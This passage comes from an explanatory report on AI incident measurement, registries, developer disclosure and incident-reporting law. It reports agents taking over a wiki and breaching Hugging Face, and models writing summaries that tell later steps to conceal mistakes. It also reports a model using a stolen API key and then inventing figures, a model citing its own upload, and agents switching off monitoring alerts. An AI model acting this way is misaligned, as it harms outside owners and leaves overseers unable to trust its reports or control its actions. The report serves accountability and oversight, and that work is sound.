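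Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case and discusses three possible denominators. One is every output a model produces, including the many that no doctor sees. Another is every clinical decision in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation. The broadest is every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital has 10 harmful errors in a year with 1 million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 20,000 encounters (invented figures). The error rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 2,000 encounters, so a vendor would naturally prefer the rate per output.

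Counting decisions seems the most useful of the three, because those are the moments when AI can change a patient's treatment. Most electronic records don't flag them, though better logging could fix that. Even then, a rate wouldn't show that AI caused the errors, so researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used AI with similar patients whose doctors didn't. Santoro also wants hospitals to break the rates down by race, gender and insurance status, since an average can hide poor results for one group.

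### Why vehicle crashes are an exception

Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars. A crash is a distinct event that usually leaves physical evidence, and a US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes that meet certain criteria. The share of crashes that are recorded should therefore be high and fairly steady. Miles driven are a natural denominator, because each mile is an opportunity to crash.

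NHTSA recorded 537 crashes involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance these vehicles drove grew from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Someone who saw only the counts would have concluded that the technology was getting worse.

But the denominator, miles driven, is less solid than Santoro suggests. NHTSA supplied the crash data but not the mileage. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between annual estimates from an industry association. For 2025, they started from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had posted on X. They then scaled these up using the average of two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%.

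That choice affects the size of the improvement but probably not its direction. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with 49% and about 7.5 with 68%, both below the 2024 figure. NHTSA's data also have faults, since two companies may report the same crash. The fall in the rate doesn't show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. That would require comparing their crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads.

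### Estimating harm rates elsewhere

The AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact are working together on a way to make similar estimates for other kinds of harm. Santoro advises the project. Mengesha and colleagues from these organisations have published a framework for it.

An analyst begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For automated vehicles, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles they drive on US public roads in a calendar year. Settling these details before counting removes much of the ambiguity about what an incident is.

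The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure for two periods, preferably from direct measurements. If there are none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate. Counts from news-based registries mostly serve as a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record.

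The two trends together give one of four results:

- **Escalating:** exposure and the harm rate are both rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising but the harm rate is falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling but the harm rate is rising.
- **Receding:** both are falling.

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable. The framework also gives a probability for each result. The analyst states how far off each estimate might be, for example by a factor of two in either direction. A program then draws many random values from those ranges and counts how often each result occurs, lowering the probability when the direction of a trend is in doubt. The probabilities are only as reliable as the analyst's guesses about the errors, and Mengesha and colleagues call those guesses rough.

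They tried the framework on five questions.

| Question | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of automated vehicles | 537 crashes, then 1,021 | 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating (91%) |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it | 2.4 million conversations, then 4 million | 4 million relevant conversations, then 12 million | Mitigating (59%) |
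| Data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | 117 breaches of any kind at large firms, then 50; but 927 in the whole sector, then 1,300 | Number of attacks unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after a false face match | Two documented cases a year from 2022 to 2024 | Use by police in 20% of sampled cities in 2020; later figures extrapolated | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams | 48,000 complaints about investment fraud of any kind, then 73,000 | Number of attempts unknown | Unclassifiable |

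"Mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should. In both cases with that result, the total amount of harm went up.

The chatbot result also rests on much weaker evidence than the one for cars. It relies on the proportion of undesired answers in OpenAI's own tests, which Mengesha and colleagues put at 60% until July 2025, 20% for the next two months and 8% after that. Their estimated harm rate falls because this proportion fell. The estimate may well be right, but it isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer in use, and it assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace as OpenAI's.

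AIID had so few matching records that they had almost no effect on the estimate, which was in the millions. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this is typical at current levels of reporting.

The three cases are unclassifiable for different reasons. Attackers and scammers don't announce their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many there were. Mengesha and colleagues expect intentional harm to remain difficult to classify for this reason, though governments may hold better data than they publish. Wrongful arrests should be easier to classify, because the police know when they run a face-recognition search. But state and local forces, which do most face-recognition policing in the United States, don't systematically report how many searches they run.

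## How do the registries compare with what developers disclose?

Developers have much of the information that the registries lack, including logs and the denominators needed to calculate failure rates. They can also look for failures that nobody reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads real conversations and infers that the chatbot did something wrong from users' reactions, such as "I told you not to send that."

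Some failures occur before the public has access to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access to the model. Journalists could not have reported the failures unless someone at OpenAI disclosed them.

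The registries, in turn, contain information that a developer's logs don't. In example B, the case of harmful chatbot advice, the log ends when the person closes the chat. The injury and the lawsuit come later and are reported in newspapers and court files. A registry also puts cases from rival companies side by side, which no developer can do with its own logs.

A full account of example B would therefore need both. Three studies have checked how often a company's own account accompanies the public record. One looked for official responses in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and two searched companies' investor filings.

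### Official responses in AIID

AIID has tried to collect companies' accounts of their own failures. Since the start of 2023, its editors have tagged source reports that contain a response to the incident. They originally counted only official public responses from the system's alleged developer or deployer that at least acknowledged the incident directly. The idea came from cybersecurity, where companies disclose vulnerabilities in their own products.

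Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database (AIID) in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 source reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses, and these belonged to 48 incidents. But 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet AIID's definition of a response, and only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another was a report on a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn from the incidents but didn't say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

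Many of the other tagged reports recorded the reactions of people who weren't responsible for the system. One incident, in which fake nude images of pupils spread through a New Jersey high school, had 21 responses, covering parents, the school, the police and lawmakers. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of those with responses, but only 9.4% of the whole database. With no known company to respond, editors had tagged the public reaction instead.

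The remaining reports quoted companies answering questions from journalists or regulators, and the companies often blamed someone else. For example, after a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

The count of five official statements among 962 incidents doesn't measure how often companies respond, because a company may have published a statement that nobody submitted to AIID, and editors had been tagging responses for only about two years. AIID's October 2026 guide defines a response more broadly, to include any concrete action after an incident. That definition fits what editors were already recording, but it makes the tag less useful to a reader who wants only the company's own account.

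### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their *material* risks in regular filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in these filings, so they have less freedom in what they write there than in a blog post.

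In *The AI Incident Disclosure Shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched the filings for 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies and could trace only seven, or 2.3%. *Whose Risks Count?* gives the study's rate of incident-specific disclosure as 1.3%, which is lower.

*Whose Risks Count?* itself uses a much looser test. It counts an incident as disclosed if the company had told investors about the *type* of risk involved. Suppose a listed company runs the chatbot in example B, and its annual report warns that its AI products may give false or misleading answers. *Whose Risks Count?* would count the incident as disclosed because the warning covers that type of risk, but Chincholikar and Chawla would not, because the report doesn't mention the event.

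The study started with 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor (AIM), with duplicates merged, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 risk types, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a filing from before the incident with one from after it.

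| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after. This result looks far better than the earlier study's mostly because the two studies used different tests. *Whose Risks Count?* also counted the incidents that companies had reported in their filings and found 33 out of 1,901 (1.7%). Both studies show that companies hardly ever tell investors about a particular AI incident.

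The 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The undisclosed share falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any harm from AI counts. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the overall rate of prior disclosure stayed at 45%. If a company lists many types of risk, its disclosures will match many of its incidents even if it has no particular insight into any of them.

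The differences between kinds of harm are the more informative result, because the shuffling could not reproduce them. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate answers and security weaknesses, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, the Gemini chatbot made by Google, which Alphabet owns, told a student to die. Alphabet's filings already covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filing before the incident or the one after.

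*Whose Risks Count?* attributes the gap to whether anyone can make a company pay for the harm. A person harmed by discrimination may be able to complain or sue, so the harm can cost the company money and concern its investors, but no one person can sue because news has become less reliable. The explanation is plausible, but the study looked only at what companies disclosed and had no data on what the incidents cost them.

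Disclosure of risk types has improved quickly. The share of cases in which the risk type was undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added AI to their lists of risks after the release of ChatGPT. But they seldom revise those lists in response to incidents. In 746 of the 845 cases where the company had already disclosed the risk type, it either left the passage unchanged after the incident or changed it without adding anything about that risk. Meta added AI agents to its description without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Tesla was an exception in July 2022, when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash.

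A company can leave an incident out of its filings without breaking any rule. The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and the company makes that judgement first. One misleading picture in Google's search results is financially trivial for a company with Alphabet's revenue, even if it harms the person pictured. Company size may also explain why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before only 12 of its 72. *Whose Risks Count?* therefore treats a missing risk type as a lack of disclosure, not as a violation. The company may also have described the incident elsewhere, such as on its website or in a report to a regulator.

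SEC filings can't fill the registries' gaps for most of the industry. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, a private company, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* mentions that OpenAI has delayed its plans to sell shares to the public. Until it sells them, the public depends on what OpenAI discloses voluntarily and what others find out.

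### The wiki incident

Both routes were involved in September 2026, when outsiders found evidence of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had made only about 20 edits to it in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. Somebody had deleted the pages, and the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, so their total could differ from a count of pages or surviving edits.

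The agents belonged to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the episode for weeks. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged an investigation.

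OpenAI had handled an earlier case differently. In July, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, allows a rough chronology:

- **July 11–13:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- **July 20:** OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried out the attack.
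- **August 26:** OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, publish their own findings on the same day.

OpenAI explained the difference by saying that the breach had security consequences for another organisation, whereas the wiki episode had looked like a research finding. The Next Web accepts this distinction. The distinction doesn't fully justify OpenAI's silence about the wiki, because the wiki also belonged to somebody else, who had an interest in knowing where thousands of posts had come from.

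In both cases, someone outside OpenAI was the first to disclose the incident. Hugging Face could report an attack on its own systems, and the wiki kept a history that anyone could examine. If the agents had left their messages on a private server inside OpenAI, neither a victim nor an outside researcher could have found them.

OpenAI also argued that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The company has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but those reports go to authorities, not the public. The code's categories, such as serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health or property, don't obviously fit thousands of strange posts on an abandoned wiki.

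### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published its reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, together with six reports. *Misalignment* here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so the framework covers flaws that have hurt nobody as well as incidents.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company's safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown, and whether the case affected anyone outside the company, and they decide whether to publish it. They assign each case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

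| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require notice to third parties or a wider safety review | None |

An employee who flags a case can ask for it to be made public, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff decide. A published report describes what happened, any resulting harm, and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

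OpenAI intends to publish even when it hasn't fully explained or corrected the behaviour, whereas in software security a flaw is usually repaired before it is published. Publishing before a repair seems reasonable for most misalignment. A report that a model hid its own mistakes generally doesn't give attackers something to copy, as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would (see example A). A complete repair could also take a very long time, since OpenAI doesn't claim to have solved alignment.

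### The first six reports

Two of the six cases concern summaries. During a long task, a model may summarize its progress and then continue from that summary. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, several instances of the model wrote summaries with instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* adds that some of the instructions were to invent missing information.

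In two other cases, models went too far in looking for a source. One model had to find earnings figures for a county in California. It searched public code for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and used one without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source. The other model had to list large lakes and cite a web page. It worked out the answer with a program, uploaded the result to the internet, and cited its own upload without telling the user.

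The last two cases resemble the wiki incident. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, a group of agents shared files through a public file-hosting site, although they had been told to use only local files.

Financial Express lists when OpenAI discovered the cases. OpenAI found the altered instructions in the unreleased model on August 9, 38 days before publication, and the concealed mistakes on July 9, 69 days before. It had known about the California and lake cases since May 25, 114 days before publication. OpenAI had no disclosure targets at the time, but outsiders can compare these delays with the new goal of six or twelve business days.

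An incident can happen long before anyone discovers it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what is evidently the lakes case to October 2025. If so, the behaviour went unnoticed for about seven months, and the public learned of it about eleven months after it happened. A publication target can shorten only the time between discovery and publication.

### How much the reports reveal

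The six reports contain information that no news-based registry could have found. IANS says that OpenAI detected the cases during training or evaluation, where customers and journalists would not have seen them. The reports can also help other developers. For example, a company whose agents continue long tasks from their own summaries now knows to check those summaries for instructions that nobody gave.

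But OpenAI chose the six cases, which it described as an initial set that didn't cover every known case or continuing investigation. A reader can't tell whether they are typical of what its staff see or just the easiest to explain in public. OpenAI had previously called its disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework makes them more regular but gives outsiders no say in what OpenAI publishes.

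OpenAI also warns that the cases don't show how often models misbehave. To calculate a rate, readers would need the total number of summaries checked, in addition to the 27 that were altered. OpenAI could publish that total from its logs, but the framework as announced deals with individual cases.

OpenAI's weakest disclosure commitment applies to the most serious events. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face breach on the large-investigation track, which has no deadline. Some flexibility is justified because a victim may need time to secure its systems before a weakness becomes public. But OpenAI could have promised a short initial notice by a fixed date and a full account later.

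All three tracks also depend on OpenAI noticing the behaviour. In a further report in October 2026, OpenAI said that agents had weakened or switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour during two internal coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Bloomberg). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was still assessing whether this reflected a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. That month, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

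OpenAI deserves some credit for these two disclosures, since it reported an embarrassing failure and let outsiders test its monitoring. The disclosures also mean that if OpenAI reports few or no incidents in a month, its models may have behaved well or its monitoring may have missed what they did.

### Reports from other developers

Other developers have disclosed similar events, though mostly one at a time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened. For example, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

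Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a regular series is its Risk Reports. The August 2026 report has sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on risks from automated research, and METR published outside reviews of both sections in October and November. A Risk Report assesses how dangerous a company's models could be as a whole, so it can put a single event into context. Individual events should become public sooner under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's approach has the advantage of outside review, which lets someone other than the developer judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

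Neither Google nor Meta appears to have a comparable schedule for publishing reports of individual cases. OpenAI said in September that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Without common criteria, comparing companies by the number of cases they publish would reward secrecy, because the developer with the most cases may be the one that looks hardest and reports most openly.

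### Do the registries take these reports in?

No registry appears to import developers' reports routinely. Anyone can submit one to AIID, but many of the new cases would fit its rules badly. AIID excludes tests without outside consequences by default, which probably rules out the altered summaries. The wiki incident and the exposed API key are stronger candidates because both involved something that belonged to an outsider. An editor would still have to decide whether the owner was harmed or nearly harmed.

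AIM could pick up the reports from the many news articles about them. Most of those articles describe all six cases together, so AIM would probably create a single record for OpenAI's announcement. Someone who later searched AIM for agents that misuse passwords might therefore miss the California case.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) seems the best fit for the six cases OpenAI reported, because it accepts individual occurrences that harmed nobody. It could hold each case as a separate entry with its own classification. The entries would be only as detailed as OpenAI's reports, because AVID has no access to the logs behind those reports.

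Registries will also have to choose a date for each case. The model evidently uploaded its list of lakes in October 2025, OpenAI discovered this in May 2026, and the public heard about it in September 2026. AIID's rules favour the date of the event, so it would count the case in 2025, while a registry that used the date of the news coverage would count it in 2026.

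## What must be reported to governments, and does it reach the public?

OpenAI can change its own disclosure rules at any time, but the EU and California legally require developers to report certain serious incidents to a government, and New York will soon do the same. Governments can demand facts that no journalist could obtain. But these laws require reports only in severe cases, and the public will see very little of what companies report.

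| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, largest models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
| What triggers the duty | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits in days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
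| Who receives the report | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | Reports go to authorities only | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

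The EU's AI Act identifies *high-risk* systems mostly by their use. Its list includes AI that filters job applications, assesses people's credit or decides which emergency calls come first. Article 73 requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to report any serious incident. Agarwal and Nene quote the Act's definition, under which an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

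- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link sooner. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack too low a priority, the patient dies, and the provider hears of it on March 1. The provider must report the death as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and by March 11 at the latest. If it doesn't have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

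The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This helps keep the failure reproducible.

Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident happened, which must notify the European Commission immediately. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, made an exception for high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that are part of a very large online platform. Those reports generally go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

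Companies in some sectors report most harm under other laws. Makers of medical devices, for example, must file an Article 73 report only for breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar split in finance, where a discriminatory loan decision would require a report under the AI Act but a computer failure would fall under the sector's own rules. Even a regulator with full access to the Article 73 reports would therefore have an incomplete picture of AI incidents.

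The public would have far less information. Article 73 doesn't provide for publishing reports, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what the authorities obtain. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a provider it supervises has broken the rules, so an incident could become public that way, perhaps long after it happened.

### When Article 73 takes effect

The starting date of August 2026 is now misleading. Articles written before the Omnibus usually give it, as did the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement of its draft guidance.

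The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main obligations that follow. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have formally applied since August 2, 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the classification rules don't apply until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

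Judging by how the chapters fit together, it seems nobody has to file an Article 73 report before those dates, though a regulator or court could read them differently. Shortly before the final vote, Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules that would move to late 2027.

### The largest models in the EU

Companies such as OpenAI already have a separate duty under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. Providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus did not change this duty's timetable, according to the National Law Review. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

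The phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the EU's voluntary code of practice adds fixed reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. According to The Next Web, these include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and its fields follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Ezell and colleagues examined a late draft of the code, which committed companies to reconstruct the chain of events as far as possible and analyse its root cause. News-based registries lack this information. However, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do this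 analysis or what evidence to use.

The AI Office can demand information without waiting for a report. On August 29, 2026, it sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about the safety and monitoring of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Commission hasn't publicly identified the companies that received the safety requests. Regulators may therefore learn a good deal about an incident without outsiders knowing that the regulators asked.

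### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, which train the most computationally demanding models. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
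- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for "catastrophic" at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can require a report when nobody has been harmed.

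The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires little detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It need not include the model's version or any logs. The information about internal use is still useful, because journalists rarely hear about failures inside a company.

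California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters (2025) notes that the report won't identify the models involved.

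It will be hard to make the report both anonymous and usefully detailed, because so few companies develop frontier models. Informed readers will recognise the Hugging Face breach if the report describes an attack on a platform for sharing AI models. But if it gives only the number of security incidents, other developers will learn almost nothing about how to prevent them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. A developer that investigates for two weeks before determining that an incident occurred could therefore have a later deadline in New York, even though its reporting period is shorter.

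### Events that fall outside the triggers

The wiki episode, in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant website with posts, exposed a gap in these laws. The gap is easier to see in a simplified version of the episode.

*Example C (invented).* During a long task, a developer's agents find an old public forum that anyone can edit, and leave thousands of notes for each other there. They use no stolen passwords and expose no private data. The forum's owner spends a weekend deleting the notes.

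The table applies the triggers to this case and to the two earlier examples.

| | A: a prompt defeats four models' safeguards | B: a person follows a chatbot's advice and is hurt | C: agents fill a forum with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73, once it takes effect | No, because no harm has resulted | Probably not, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system | No, for the same reason, and the harm isn't serious |
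| EU, Article 55 | No, because no harm has resulted | Yes, if the injury is serious and the model is in the systemic-risk category | Probably not |
| California | No | Probably not, because bad advice isn't a loss of control | Only if the agents deceived their developer and thereby showed a higher catastrophic risk |

In Example C, nobody was injured, the damage to the forum was minor, and the agents used the forum as any visitor could. If they had needed the owner's password, the developer would have had to consider whether the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

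California's fourth category comes closest. If the agents used the forum to hide from the developer's monitoring, that could count as deception, but the developer would still have to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The forum's owner can see the notes but can't tell whether the agents were hiding or only needed somewhere to store information, because that evidence is in the developer's logs.

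Developers therefore make the first judgement about what they must report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal response plan that covers more kinds of safety incident than the law does. Staff investigate each incident, then determine whether it meets the legal criteria for a report. This order is sensible because nobody else has the facts at that stage. But these reporting duties don't require a company to tell the regulator about an incident it considered and decided not to report.

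Even after a major security breach, it can be unclear whether the EU AI Act requires a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) writes that OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required. If that is right, OpenAI chose to report while unsure of its duty, but another company could read the same rules and decide not to.

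The triggers also miss problems that have nothing to do with agents. Agarwal and Nene argue that "serious and irreversible disruption" is too high a bar for telephone networks. If an AI system gave one district poor service for six months before engineers corrected it, the disruption wouldn't meet that test because it was reversible, even though thousands of people had bad connections.

They propose a much broader definition for telecommunications, which includes bias and "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes". That definition would close this gap, but read literally it could cover almost any surprising output, and a regulator might receive more reports than its staff could read. A narrower rule might require a report whenever an agent acts on someone else's website or systems without permission. That would cover the wiki episode without covering every odd answer from a chatbot,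 though lawmakers would have to decide what counts as permission on a site that anyone can edit.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

Countries that write their own reporting rules will collect different facts about similar events. The OECD published its common reporting framework in February 2025 to make national reports comparable. Governments can use its criteria in their own reporting forms, but the framework doesn't oblige anyone to report.

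The EU may bring the OECD's framework into wider use. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a template for Article 73 reports, and A&O Shearman notes that the draft is meant to align with the framework and the OECD's news monitor. The guidance was originally due by August 2025, but the Commission still hadn't published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline after the Omnibus.

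Only seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory, which limits what the framework can achieve. If one country fills in all 29 and another fills in only the compulsory ones, a researcher can compare their records on just those seven. The first country's optional detail may still help someone who studies that country alone.

Countries that use the same form can also set different thresholds for reporting. Suppose two countries each have 10 serious AI incidents and 90 minor ones in a year. If one requires reports only of serious incidents and the other collects reports of all incidents, the first will have 10 records and the second 100, even if both fill in the OECD's form correctly. The OECD's framework covers hazards as well as incidents, so it can record example C, but a country's records will include such cases only if someone there has a reason to report them.

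### The argument over confidentiality

There are two good reasons to keep reports to governments private. One is that a full report may contain an attack that still works, such as the prompt in example A.

The other reason for confidentiality is candour. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper will probably write as little as the law allows, and California's requirement for a "short and plain statement" lets it write very little. Confidentiality makes it less risky to add an embarrassing detail, such as a warning that staff ignored.

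But candour also depends on what the recipient can do with the report, and a company's lawyers will consider this when they review a draft, even if the public never reads it. The new AI laws offer much less protection than US aviation's confidential system, which keeps reports from the regulator. The Commission states that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.

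Secrecy also has drawbacks for people outside the company. Suppose the developer in example B finds that a recent update made its chatbot more willing to endorse dangerous plans, and reports this to the AI Office. Another developer preparing a similar update can't read the report. The AI Incident Database's record would still be based on newspaper articles, with "allegedly" in the title and no mention of the update. If the investigation instead cleared the chatbot, the record would still link it to the injury.

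Ezell and colleagues also argue that when records stay inside a developer, outsiders can't analyse them, hold the company to account or use them to raise awareness of a risk, and the developer may not use the best methods to find the cause. Reporting to a government solves part of this problem, because officials can question a weak explanation. But independent researchers still can't check the company's reasoning or the officials' response.

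Much of the conflict over secrecy is about when to publish and how much detail to include. The case for secrecy is strongest while a flaw can still be exploited, and for material such as prompts, private conversations and logs. Once the flaw is fixed, there is only a weak case for withholding a short account that names the system and explains what went wrong. Neither California's anonymised summary nor the EU's published decisions would reliably provide such an account.

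### Combining company and public reports

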